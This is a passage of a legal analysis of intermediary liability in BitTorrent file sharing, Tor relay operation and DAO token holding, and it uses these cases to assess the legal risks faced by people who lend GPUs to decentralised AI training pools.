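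The American approach is less favourable to copyright owners. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the makers of the film *The Cobbler* traced an upload to the internet address of Thomas Gonzales, who ran an adult foster care home in Oregon where residents and visitors could use the connection. A federal appeals court held that being the registered subscriber is not enough to start an infringement lawsuit, because it does not make it plausible that the subscriber was the infringer. The court also held that Gonzales was not liable for failing to police his connection, because he had not encouraged anyone to infringe. The film's makers had to pay over $17,000 towards his legal fees.

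After that ruling, copyright owners could still seek subscribers' names from internet providers. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2020), an appeals court in Washington, D.C. allowed an adult-film company to subpoena a provider for a subscriber's name based on an IP address and other evidence of how the connection had been used. At that stage, the company was only trying to identify a possible defendant.

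People who lend GPUs would find it harder than BitTorrent seeders to blame a visitor. A guest can join a home network with a phone, but training requires a powerful graphics card in a particular machine, which may run for weeks. The coordinator may have an account name linked to the IP address. Someone who rents a GPU in a data centre and connects it to the pool also leaves a payment record.

### American damages and the question of acting together

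American recording companies began suing individual file sharers in September 2003, filing 261 lawsuits at first. When they abandoned the campaign in late 2008, they had pursued about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars.

Jammie Thomas-Rasset, from Minnesota, did not settle and went to trial over 24 songs on Kazaa, an older file-sharing network. American copyright owners can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. The Congressional Research Service gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. In 2007 a jury awarded $222,000, or $9,250 a song. The judge ordered a new trial because he had wrongly instructed the jury that offering a song counts as distributing it, even if nobody receives it. A second jury awarded $1.92 million and a third, in 2010, awarded $1.5 million. The judge cut the last award to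 $54,000, ruling it unconstitutionally severe, but in 2012 an appeals court restored the original $222,000.

The appeals court did not need to decide whether offering alone is infringement, so American law remained less settled on that point than European law after *Mircom*. The size of the damages matters more for contributors. Statutory damages depend on the number of works and the infringer's state of mind, and a defendant's small share of the labour does little to reduce them. For a dataset with 10,000 infringed books, the normal minimum of $750 a work would come to $7.5 million. Courts can go down to $200 a work for someone who had no reason to suspect infringement, which would come to $2 million. Infringers who are jointly liable for the same books would each owe the full amount. These figures apply only if a court treats the contributor as an infringer.

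Film companies later tried a cheaper method. They sued hundreds or thousands of unnamed BitTorrent users in one case, paid one filing fee, and then asked internet providers for the users' names. US procedural rules allow defendants to be sued together only if the claims against them arise from the same transaction or a connected series of transactions, and share a question of law or fact. Judges therefore had to decide whether the members of a swarm had acted together.

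Judges disagreed about whether people who shared the same film through BitTorrent could be sued in a single case. In 2011 a judge in California refused to join 188 defendants, reasoning that clicking a command to join a swarm does not make someone part of downloads by hundreds or thousands of unknown people. In 2012 a judge in Michigan allowed a single case against 21 people because each had helped to pass along pieces of the film.

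The most influential ruling on suing downloaders together came from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 2014. AF Holdings had sued 1,058 people over a pornographic film. The judges were willing to assume that people in the same swarm at the same time might be sued together, because they might well be exchanging pieces of the file. But the company had not tried to show that its defendants had overlapped. The court compared people who download the same file months apart to gamblers who play at the same blackjack table on different days, perhaps with the same strategy and the same dealer, but not together.

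Joining defendants in one case is procedural and does not make any of them liable for what the others did. The blackjack comparison is still useful for training pools, partly because it does not fully fit them. Contributors who are connected at the same time constantly exchange results, so the case for suing them together is strong. Each training step builds on the previous ones, so a contributor who joins in the fifth week starts from a model that someone who left in the first week helped to train, even though the two never dealt with each other. This differs from sharing a film, whose pieces stay the same however many people pass them on.

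### Did suing individuals reduce file sharing?

The lawsuits at first appeared to reduce music downloading. In surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, 29 per cent of American internet users said they downloaded music in spring 2003, before the lawsuits began, and 14 per cent said so at the end of the year. Some of the drop may reflect unwillingness to admit downloading to a pollster. By early 2004 the figure had risen to 18 per cent.

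*Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) directly observed how many files more than 2,000 people were sharing as the recording industry announced its threats and lawsuits. Sharing fell, and heavy sharers reacted differently from light ones. Plenty of music remained available, since a network needs only a few people to offer a song.

In April 2009 a new Swedish law let copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers identify file sharers, which suddenly raised the risk of getting caught. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with neighbouring Norway and Finland, which had no such reform, and found that internet traffic fell by 16 per cent and music sales rose by 36 per cent over the first six months. The effect then almost disappeared, probably because few people had faced any consequences.

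France tried warnings, with the threat of legal action after the third offence. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with sales in other European countries. As the French public became aware of the law, sales of songs rose by about 22 per cent and of albums by 25 per cent relative to the other countries. Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) surveyed French internet users and found no real deterrent effect. People who understood the law well tended to move to illegal sources that the authorities did not monitor. Both findings could be right if the law scared some casual users into buying music and led others to switch to unmonitored sources.

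The studies suggest that legal threats change behaviour quickly, but that the change lasts only as long as enforcement does. Such threats may disrupt a training pool more easily than a BitTorrent swarm, because a pool slows down or stops when it loses most of its machines, while one determined seeder can supply a film to the whole world. But the pool's organisers can look for replacements in countries where nobody sues.

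### From Napster to *Cox*

Copyright owners had tried from the start to sue larger targets than individual users. Napster kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers, though the songs never passed through its servers. In 2001 an appeals court found it probably liable, because it could learn of infringing files through the index and exclude the people who shared them. Napster could not comply with the resulting order and shut down.

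Napster's successors Grokster and StreamCast had no central index and could not control what people did with their software after distributing it. They relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about Sony's Betamax video recorder, which held that selling a device with substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller responsible for buyers' infringement.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected this defence. It held that *Betamax* limited only what courts may infer from a product's design, and that they may still consider other evidence of intent. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) lists the evidence the Court found: the companies courted former Napster users, a known market for infringement; they did not try to filter out infringing files; and they earned their money from advertisements, so more use meant more revenue. The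 lack of filtering would not have been enough by itself. The companies' system had no central control, but this did not protect them, and a decentralised design may not protect coordinators either.

With BitTorrent, copyright owners usually had no such company to sue, so they turned to internet providers. In about two years around 2013, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent the American provider Cox 163,148 notices, each linking an infringement to a Cox subscriber's IP address. Cox issued escalating warnings and suspensions, and could terminate a subscriber's service after 13 notices. In that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its system had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified.

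A jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 a work. The appeals court overturned the finding of vicarious liability and ordered the damages recalculated. But it upheld liability for contributing to the infringement, because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for that purpose. A claimant can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced infringement through specific acts, as Grokster did, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that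 the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged piracy, though weakly. It was therefore not liable merely because it knew about the infringement and did too little to stop it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting claimants to two grounds for liability. *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law rules, and she would have applied the law of aiding and abetting that the court used in *Taamneh*. Under that law, a person who knows that a result is substantially certain can be treated as intending it. Someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it can be liable even without wanting anyone hurt.

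Cox knew far less. A notice identified a connection, which might be used by any member of a household, a neighbour with the password, or the thousands of customers of a smaller provider that bought its access from Cox. Sotomayor also thought that the majority had made the safe harbour for providers pointless, because a provider would now face no liability even for connecting a customer who said that a competitor had cut him off for years of piracy.

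Ochoa, a law professor, shares some of these doubts. He observes that a seller of video recorders loses contact with the buyer, while an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customer and can end it once it learns what the customer is doing. He also points out that the opinion from which the majority took its "tailored" test never uses the word. Still, he thinks the decision sets a clear rule that lower courts should find easy to apply.

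### After *Cox*

Within two weeks of the decision, on 6 April 2026, the Supreme Court vacated a ruling against another provider, Grande, and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Cox*. Ochoa mentions one lower court that soon distinguished its case from *Cox*, on grounds he considers tenuous. He expects copyright owners to argue more often that knowledge of specific infringing material is evidence of inducement, and to rely on vicarious liability, which the justices did not address. He also advises hosting companies to keep their notice-and-takedown procedures, because a company whose own servers hold the copies may be a direct infringer.

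The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to win lawsuits against makers of AI tools over what some users do with them. Congress could change the result by writing its own test for secondary liability into the Copyright Act.

How *Cox* applies to a GPU contributor depends on whether the contributor is more like the subscriber or the provider. Suppose a coordinator trains a model on pirated books. Contributors whose machines only run calculations on intermediate results supply a generic service, as Cox did. Under the majority's two tests, a contributor who neither encouraged the piracy nor offered a service with no other use might escape secondary liability even while knowing about the books. Under Sotomayor's approach, the same contributor would face a greater risk of liability, because knowing that a particular run uses a particular pirated dataset is far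 more specific than anything Cox knew. A court might also decline to extend the ruling to contributors, because the majority was writing about a company that serves the general public, whereas a contributor chooses one project.

If the contributor's machine downloads and stores the books to train on them, it makes copies, which makes the contributor more like a seeder. *Cox* then offers the contributor little help, because it concerns responsibility for other people's infringement. Direct infringement in American law requires neither knowledge nor intent. But many courts ask whether the defendant, rather than just an automatic system, did the copying, so a contributor could argue that the coordinator's software chose and fetched the books. European judges have rejected a version of that argument from informed BitTorrent users.

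## Tor relay operators, 2007 to 2026

Tor is a network that lets people use the internet anonymously. Volunteers around the world run its relays, the computers that pass the traffic along. Like contributors to a training pool, they lend a machine to strangers whose purposes they do not know. A BitTorrent seeder, by contrast, knows which film is being shared. Courts have seldom held relay operators responsible for other people's traffic, but operators have faced warning letters, lawsuits and police searches over it.

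### What each operator can see

When someone opens a website through Tor, the program on their computer picks three relays and wraps the request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the rest.

The guard relay receives the user's request. Its operator can see the user's IP address, but not the website or the content. The middle relay passes the request from the guard to the exit, and its operator sees only those two relays. The exit relay removes the last layer of encryption and contacts the website. Its operator can see which website someone is visiting and read anything the website does not encrypt, but cannot see who the visitor is.

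The website records the exit's IP address as the visitor's. Police who obtain the website's logs, or a film company that watches a BitTorrent swarm, therefore find the exit operator. The website never receives the addresses of the guard and middle relays. The inquiry usually stops at the exit, because a properly configured relay keeps no records that lead further back. The Tor Project, which develops the software, offers a public search tool that shows whether an address belonged to a relay on a given date. Connections to websites hosted inside the Tor network, such as darknet markets, do not pass through an exit.

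Operators can choose to run only a middle relay or a bridge (an entry point that Tor does not list publicly), or to run an exit with a policy that refuses certain kinds of connection.

A contributor to a training pool most resembles a middle relay. The contributor's machine handles numbers that mean little by themselves, and someone harmed by the finished model has no record of the contributor's address. But the other machines in the pool have that address, so an investigator could join a permissionless pool and collect the addresses of everyone in it, as film companies do in BitTorrent swarms. If each machine downloads its own share of the training data, the site hosting the data also records the contributor's address.

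### The Graz conviction

On 30 June 2014 the regional criminal court in Graz, Austria, convicted a 22-year-old Tor exit relay operator of aiding the distribution of child abuse images. It sentenced him to three months in prison, suspended for three years. Police had raided his flat in the city on 28 November 2012, after somebody used his exit for illegal material. Early reports of the verdict wrongly suggested that running an exit relay was itself a crime.

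The court based the conviction on the operator's own statements. According to husovec.eu's *Austrian Court Sentenced a Tor Exit Node Operator*, it cited chat logs in which he told an unidentified correspondent "You can host child porn on our servers" and recommended Tor for the purpose. *Tor Exit Operator convicted in Austrian lower court* (Btfsplk, 2014) quotes a summary of a German-language press report, which says that when someone asked him whether he knew that people could distribute such images through Tor, he replied, in cruder terms, that he did not care. According to the same summary, running an exit is legal in Austria. The operator admitted that the chat logs were real but said that the prosecution had taken them out of context, because he had recommended Tor for hosting anything anonymously.

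Under Austrian law, a person who aids a crime must at least accept that it may happen. Providing a relay would not normally show this, as husovec.eu explains, so the evidence of it came from the chats. The chats also bear on the mere-conduit exemption, which fits exit relays well but is lost if a provider deliberately collaborates with a user in illegal acts. According to husovec.eu, a court may punish an operator who encourages identifiable wrongdoers, but a loose reading of "deliberate collaboration" would make it easy to criminalise relay operators in general.

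The verdict is weak legal authority. Both accounts rely on press reports from the week of the trial, before the court had issued written reasons. The operator did not appeal because he could not afford to. Moritz Bartl of Torservers, a group that supports relays, believed an appeal could easily have succeeded. The judges in the later CyberBunker case required more than a defendant's acceptance that some customers were probably committing some offence. Under that test, a general boast to an unidentified correspondent would prove little unless the correspondent had some connection to the images in the charge.

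Still, the case shows that a few chat messages can make one relay operator look like an accomplice when another operator running an identical relay would not. The same applies to someone who contributes computing power to a training pool and writes in its chat room that the model will be ideal for fraud and that this is fine.

### Open Wi-Fi and *McFadden*

In Germany, operators had more to fear from civil claims. The Telemedia Act of 2007 protected mere conduits, including anyone who provided access to a network. German courts took this to rule out damages but not court orders, which they could still issue under a doctrine called *Störerhaftung*, roughly "disturber liability". It applied to anyone who was neither the perpetrator nor an accomplice but had willingly contributed to an infringement in some way and neglected a reasonable duty to prevent it.

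A copyright owner could therefore send the holder of an internet connection a lawyer's letter, demand a promise to stop, and charge for the letter. Copyright owners usually targeted operators of open Wi-Fi hotspots because the actual infringer was often impossible to find, according to SKW Schwarz's *The Story Of Dead Island, Open Wi-Fi Access And Liability* (2018).

Sony Music pursued Tobias McFadden, who sold and rented out lighting and sound equipment near Munich. He offered free Wi-Fi without a password, and somebody had used it to share one of Sony's albums. In September 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that he was a mere conduit and owed no damages. Sony could still ask for an order to prevent further infringements, and could recover the cost of obtaining one.

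Of the measures a court could order, the judges rejected monitoring everything that passed through the connection and thought that closing it altogether would go too far. They accepted a password, provided that users had to reveal their identity to get it, because people who cannot act anonymously are less likely to infringe. This condition is hard to apply to Tor, because a relay cannot identify the people who use it, and the network would lose its purpose if it could.

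The ruling also showed that the European exemption may not cover volunteers, because it applies only to services provided as an economic activity, normally for payment. McFadden qualified because the free Wi-Fi advertised his business. The German statute also protected private and unpaid providers. A volunteer in a training pool who relied on a European exemption would have to address this limit as well as the problem that a GPU alters data.

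### *Dead Island*

The defendant in the leading case on Tor exits was a German IT specialist who ran five public Wi-Fi hotspots and two channels from the Tor network behind one IP address. In 2011, a company that held the rights to the computer game *Dead Island* warned him twice about file sharing through his connection. On 6 January 2013, somebody used the connection to offer parts of the game to others. The company sent a third letter in March and then sued. The defendant said he had not shared anything himself.

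The regional court in Düsseldorf ordered him to stop and to pay €651.80 for the letter. In March 2017 the higher regional court rejected his appeal. Brüß (2017), a German lawyer, reports that the judges applied *McFadden* and considered it irrelevant whether the infringer had used the Wi-Fi or the Tor exit, or whether the defendant ran his network privately or as a business. They held that he should have protected the hotspots with a password and blocked file-sharing programs on the Tor exit.

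The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided the final appeal, *Dead Island*, on 26 July 2018. It held that under the old law a private operator had to secure the connection from the day it opened, while a business had to do so only after a warning. A duty to act without any cause would have burdened a lawful business too heavily. The warning did not have to concern the same work, because a password or a block on file sharing deters infringement of any work. The defendant had received warnings in 2011, so he was liable whether he counted as a private operator or a business. Asking users not to do anything illegal was not enough. The court left open whether Tor's anonymity might justify stricter duties.

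The duty to block depended on the first court's largely untested finding that the defendant could keep file-sharing programs out by closing the ports they use, which are the numbered channels that sort internet traffic. He did not dispute this on his first appeal, and by the time he did, it was too late. To show that its remedies under the new law were inadequate, the games company itself later argued that closing ports does not work, because modern file-sharing programs no longer keep to particular ones. The judges held both sides to the original finding, so the case settles much less about what is technically possible on Tor than its wording suggests.

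The law had changed while the case was pending. Since 13 October 2017, a person harmed by a user's illegal act can no longer claim damages from an access provider, obtain an order for it to stop, or recover the cost of pursuing either. In exchange, the reform gave owners of intellectual property a right to demand that a provider block the use of certain information to prevent a repeat of the infringement, but only if they have no other remedy and the block is reasonable and proportionate.

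As written, this blocking claim applied only to Wi-Fi operators, while the protection applied to every access provider. Copyright owners would therefore have had no claim against the operator of a Tor exit on a wired connection. EU law requires member states to make court orders available against intermediaries whose services people use to infringe, so the BGH extended the blocking claim to wired connections by analogy. It then overturned the order against the defendant and sent the case back so that the company could say which blocking measure it wanted. The €651.80 remained payable because the right to that money depended on the law in March 2013.

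An exit operator in Germany can therefore still face an order. Apart from closing ports, the court mentioned requiring passwords and, in the most extreme case, closing the connection completely. The reform forbids public authorities to demand passwords or a permanent shutdown from Wi-Fi operators, but the judges found that this ban does not bind courts. They also found that the rights of the operator and the users can prevail if an order would threaten the service as a whole and noticeably restrict lawful use, while only a few minor infringements are likely. This limit may be an exit operator's best defence, since a relay that had to identify its users could not continue.

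### How the reform worked in practice

Parliament had asked for a review after two years. Bundesregierung (2019), the federal government's report, records that neither access providers nor copyright owners were satisfied. Access providers felt only slight relief. They said that the uncertainty had shifted to which measures a court might demand, and that effective blocking was too much work for a small business or a private person. Copyright owners said that lawsuits over blocking took too long. They also disputed whether the rule that spares Wi-Fi operators the out-of-court costs of a blocking claim should extend to wired connections.

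Warning letters continued after the law changed. Providers suspected that some senders hoped to be paid by people who did not know about the change. Copyright owners answered that they needed the letters to find out whether the holder of an IP address was the infringer or only ran a hotspot, because the address alone does not show this. Tor exit operators can expect such letters for the same reason.

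The government had no reliable figures on the number of hotspots. It cited a survey for the industry association Bitkom in which 84 per cent of hotspot users said that free public Wi-Fi had become more common over the previous two years, but the two sides disagreed about whether the law was the cause. The government decided not to amend the statute for the time being. It considered the position of wired operators with Tor exits clear enough after *Dead Island*, and left the courts to decide whether the blocking claim applied to all other internet providers. A Munich court had already ruled that it did. Germany replaced the Telemedia Act in 2024, when it adapted its law to the Digital Services Act, and kept a blocking claim.

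GPU contributors gain little from this reform, because it freed only people who transmit data or provide access to a network. Someone who lends a processor does neither, so the older doctrine could in principle still apply to them. They contribute willingly to the result, so their liability would depend on whether they neglected a duty. By analogy with the rules for businesses, a contributor would probably have no duty to investigate every training run. But after a specific warning that a run uses pirated books, it would be reasonable to expect them to leave. A contributor who stayed could face a court order and have to pay for the warning letter, even if no court regarded them as an infringer.

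### American law and its untested defences

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues in its *Legal FAQ* for relay operators that running a relay, including an exit, is legal under US law. The EFF relies on section 230 and on the copyright safe harbour for transmission, since a relay passes material on without changing it.

The guidance covers only the United States, was last reviewed in March 2023, and does not guarantee that an operator will stay out of trouble. The EFF knew of nobody who had been sued or prosecuted for running a relay, but noted that no court had yet decided how the copyright safe harbour or the rules on secondary liability apply to Tor.

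In 2015 the company behind the film *Dallas Buyers Club* sued the unknown user of an IP address in Oregon for sharing the film through BitTorrent. The address belonged to John Huszar, who ran a small internet business and had a Tor exit on one of his servers. The company claimed that he had downloaded the film, not that he had run a relay, so the case does not contradict the EFF. Huszar denied the claim and said he had never heard of the film.

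Huszar's worst problems came from his handling of evidence, not from the law on relays. In January 2016, after he knew about the lawsuit, he ran a repair tool that overwrote the server's hard drives. A magistrate judge recommended that he lose the case by default, but the district judge disagreed (Simon 2017, *Dallas Buyers Club v. Huszar*). The district judge found that Huszar should have preserved the drives, but that he sincerely believed a Tor exit would hold nothing to identify the infringer. A default would also have amounted to a finding that he had downloaded the film. The judge instead ordered a lesser penalty, that the jury be told it could presume the lost evidence favoured the film company.

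Huszar was representing himself at the time. The film company had also sent a list of statements for his business to admit or deny, and nobody answered it. In American procedure, unanswered statements normally count as admitted, and one of these was that he had distributed the film illegally. The magistrate judge relied on this to find wilful infringement. According to TorrentFreak's *Tor Exit Node Operator Dodges Bullet in Piracy Lawsuit*, the finding was set aside only because a lawyer later noticed that the company had sent the list before Huszar was a defendant.

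In February 2018 his lawyers finally raised the main question, whether the safe harbour for transmission protects the operator of an exit relay. Stevens, Edmondson and colleagues (2018) argued that it protected him completely, because other people start the connections that pass through an exit, and the relay forwards them automatically without choosing or altering anything. The argument follows the statute closely, but the EFF's statement five years later suggests that no court ever ruled on it. One possible obstacle is that the safe harbour requires a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A relay has no account holders to cut off, so a judge would have to decide whether the requirement does not apply or cannot be met.

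A court has applied section 230 to the organisation that develops Tor. Proskauer's *The Tor Browser Afforded CDA Immunity for Dark Web Transactions* describes a claim over an illegal drug that someone advertised on a darknet market. The court found that Tor was an "interactive computer service", because its browser gives many users access to servers, and that the claim treated it as the publisher of somebody else's advertisement. The reasoning would probably also help a relay operator, whose machine is part of the same service.

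The Supreme Court's two rulings on secondary liability, *Taamneh* and *Cox*, came after the EFF's review and strengthen exit operators' position. Tor has many lawful uses, so after *Cox* an operator would risk secondary liability for copyright infringement mainly by encouraging it, for example by advertising an exit as a safe way to pirate films. No court seems to have decided a relay operator's liability in 2025 or 2026.

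The EFF warns Tor exit operators not to look at the traffic, because reading or recording other people's communications can break American wiretap laws. An operator's ignorance is therefore partly a legal duty. Contributors of computing power don't have this excuse. Nothing forbids them to read the description of a training run or look at the data their own machine receives, and a judge may ask why they did not.

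### Investigations without liability

In Germany and the United States, among other countries, police can search the home or other premises of a person who is not a suspect if they have sufficient grounds to expect evidence there. They can therefore seize an exit operator's computer and keep it for months, even if the operator has a complete defence against liability.

The EFF gives two examples of authorities wrongly targeting relay operators. In 2016, Seattle police mistakenly raided the home of a privacy activist who ran an exit relay. In April 2017, Russian authorities wrongly arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher who ran a relay, after online posts called for violence at protests. He spent months in detention and under house arrest before they cleared him.

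The best-documented recent case concerns Artikel 5, a German association that runs exit relays. On 16 August 2024 armed police searched its registered address, a board member's home and office, which they had also searched in 2017. A reply to the association's statement, volker (2024) in *Artikel 5 e.V*, reproduces the statement in full. During the search, which lasted an hour and a half, officers threatened to take the equipment the board member's software business depended on if he did not cooperate. They left with little more than a burnt-out middle relay and some bills. The board member refused to keep lending his address while the association ran exits, so the members had to choose between finding a new address, giving up their exits and dissolving the association.

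Four months later, the association obtained access to the court file. It was not allowed to publish the documents, so the only account is its own summary, *An update regarding the raid in August* (Gero, 2024). Police were investigating an unsuccessful attempt to groom a child online. They had a list of IP addresses that the suspect had supposedly used. One belonged to the association and others to different exit operators. Some of those operators were also German organisations, and as far as the association knew, police had not visited any of them.

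According to Gero, several pages of the file showed that investigators knew the registered address was a private home and had known from early on that the server was not there. At least some of them understood how Tor works. The association suspected that the people who requested and approved the search had not read or understood the whole file, though it did not rule out hostility. Its legal complaint was still pending that December.

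Compensation is possible but slow and partial. Police visited another German operator, volker, at six in the morning about two years earlier. He eventually recovered part of the cost of his seized hardware and his lawyer under a law compensating people for unjustified criminal investigations.

The EFF advises against running an exit at home. It recommends renting space from a commercial provider that knows about the relay, using a separate IP address, keeping personal data off the machine, and labelling the address so investigators can quickly recognise it as an exit. Police came to Artikel 5's registered address even though its server was not at the board member's home, so hosting a relay elsewhere may protect the equipment better than the people who run it.

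GPU contributors would find the advice harder to follow, because many join a pool to use a graphics card they have at home. Police investigating a run that produced an abuse-image generator could treat every participating computer as a source of evidence, including those whose owners believed they were training something else. Contributors could reduce this risk by keeping a record of which run they joined, when, and what the coordinator told them about it. Coordinators could help by publishing dated records of which machines took part in which run, much as the Tor Project does for relays, but claimants could also use those records to identify people to sue.

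## Blockchain node operators and token holders, 2019 to 2026

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions maintained by many separately owned computers, called nodes. Anyone can run a node on an open blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, just as anyone can run a Tor relay. Tor relay operators are mostly volunteers, but many people who support a blockchain expect to earn tokens, which are digital units that the blockchain records and holders can usually sell. Some tokens also give holders votes and a share of income. Several training pools pay their contributors in tokens, and a contributor whose tokens carry these rights may look more like an owner than a supplier.

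American courts have considered this question in cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups whose token holders make decisions by voting on a blockchain, often without registering a company.

### Partners without meaning to be

People who start a business together usually register a company, and if it fails they normally lose only what they put in. If they register nothing, they may be in a partnership by default. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they intended to be. For example, two friends who buy a van, do removals at weekends and split the takings are partners.

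To decide whether people are partners, courts look for a right to take part in managing the business, a sharing of profits and losses, and contributions of money, property or services. The right to take part in management matters most. Sharing profits is only evidence of a partnership, but the law presumes that a person who receives a share of the profits is a partner. The presumption does not apply if the share is a wage or a fee for services, which would help a contributor who is only paid for computing power.

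Partners are jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts, including damages for a wrong that one partner commits in the course of the business, even if the others knew nothing about it. This makes the partnership theory dangerous for contributors, who could otherwise often escape liability after *Taamneh* and *Cox* because they merely supplied a service and did not share the wrongdoer's purpose.

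### *Sarcuni*: every token holder a partner

The first test of the theory came after a theft from bZx, a service for lending cryptocurrency and trading it with borrowed money. Its founders, Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean, controlled it through a company, bZeroX, until August 2021, when they handed it to a DAO and dissolved the company. Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked the service to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

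That November a bZx developer opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email. The document gave a hacker the developer's private keys, which the hacker used to take about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan that, according to the users, would take thousands of years to repay them in full. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued the founders, two of their companies and two investors as partners in the DAO.

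In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the federal court for the Southern District of California found that the users' allegations, if true, plausibly described a partnership, because token holders could propose and vote on decisions and could vote to pay themselves from the treasury. The defendants argued that these rights were narrow and that making every token holder personally liable would radically expand partnership law. The judge responded that partners need not control the whole business, and that the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as a company with limited liability.

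The judge then reasoned that anyone holding a token was a partner. The founders and investors had allegedly taken part in decisions, which only token holders could do, so he inferred that they held tokens. He dismissed the claims against the two companies because nobody had alleged that either held tokens, helped to manage the DAO or shared its profits. One of them was running the trading platform at the time of the theft, so operating the infrastructure was not enough to make a company a partner, which is encouraging for contributors who have no votes.

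The partnership theory also avoided the need to show that each contributor owed users a duty of care, which would probably defeat an ordinary negligence claim. The DAO plausibly owed its users a duty because it held out its service as safe and had suffered three hacks in 2020. Each partner would then be liable for the DAO's negligence, even without having dealt with any user. The service's terms of use did not help the defendants, since the link to them was at the bottom of the homepage, below at least 18 others, and users did not have to click to agree.

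Bean escaped for the time being on a different ground, which was that the court lacked power over Bean personally. A court needs such power over each defendant, and a California court does not gain it over a partner merely because the partnership does business there. A contributor on another continent could have the same defence, but it would not prevent a suit elsewhere.

### The Ooki DAO and Lido

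In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the founders of the same organisation, by then renamed the Ooki DAO, and sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The founders neither admitted nor denied the CFTC's findings. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2023) quotes the CFTC's allegation that they had moved to a DAO to make the business "enforcement-proof".

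The CFTC described the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted, a narrower group than the one in *Sarcuni*. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this definition gave token holders a reason not to vote.

Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that doing so might have marked a person as one of its members. Four outside groups filed briefs instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the CFTC could sue, and in June 2023 it entered a default judgment. The DAO had to pay $643,542 and stop trading permanently, according to the CFTC (2023), and the order also applied to companies that provided its web hosting and domain names. The judgment was against the DAO, not individual voters,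 and it carries little weight as precedent because the DAO did not argue its side.

The third case was about the sale of tokens. Lido pools people's cryptocurrency and stakes it, committing it as security so that they can earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's own tokens on an exchange, lost money, and claimed that Lido should have registered them as securities. He sued the DAO and four investment firms he considered partners in it. Lido's side argued that the DAO was only software and could not be sued.

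In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the claims against the DAO and three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. Midpage's case summary, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, records that he dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures. He found that Samuels had adequately alleged that the other three were active partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) stresses that the three participated meaningfully in the DAO and notes that the judge left the exact limits of the partnership for a later stage of the case.

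| Case | Who was exposed | Conduct that exposed them | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sarcuni* (March 2023) | Anyone holding a token | Holding it, with its right to vote and possible income | Motion to dismiss |
| *Ooki DAO* (June 2023) | The DAO, made up of holders who had voted | Running an illegal trading platform | Default judgment |
| *Samuels* (November 2024) | The DAO and three large investors | Allegedly taking an active part in the DAO | Motion to dismiss |

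The *Samuels* court dismissed one passive investor, so critics in the industry overstated the ruling when they told DL News that even posting in a forum could now make a person liable. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, raises a stronger concern, that someone who buys a token later might take on unlimited liability for earlier debts. California's partnership statute partly addresses this, because new partners are not personally liable for debts from before they joined. But a training pool could easily incur its largest debt while a contributor is a member. If the coordinator copied pirated books during the run, every partner at the time might owe the full damages.

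Later rulings have let such claims proceed without settling who is a partner. In autumn 2025 judges refused to send two of them to private arbitration because the defendants had asked too late, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025). One was *Samuels*, and the other was a suit against alleged partners in a DAO called Compound. In the Compound case, the federal appeals court for the western states added that people who had not signed the arbitration agreement could not use it, according to *9th Circuit* (Mealey's, 2025). None of these cases seems to have ended with a court ordering a small token holder to pay.

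The surest protection is to register a legal entity. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming have passed laws limiting the liability of DAO members. A contributor cannot make that choice alone, so if a pool pays in voting tokens, its contributors depend on the coordinator to have registered an entity. Unlike an investor, a contributor may become a token holder simply by being paid.

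### Who counts as a money transmitter

For people who only run the network, the question is instead whether they control anything that belongs to others. American law requires money transmitters, businesses that accept money or a substitute for it and pass it on, to register, verify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In May 2019 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that applies these rules, issued guidance on how they cover cryptocurrency.

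FinCEN classified participants by what they do. A company that holds and moves cryptocurrency for customers is a money transmitter, as is a service that accepts and forwards funds to hide their origin. Those who only supply software for people to store their own cryptocurrency, or develop a program that hides the origin of funds, are not. Existing rules also exclude those who only provide a money transmitter with communication or network access.

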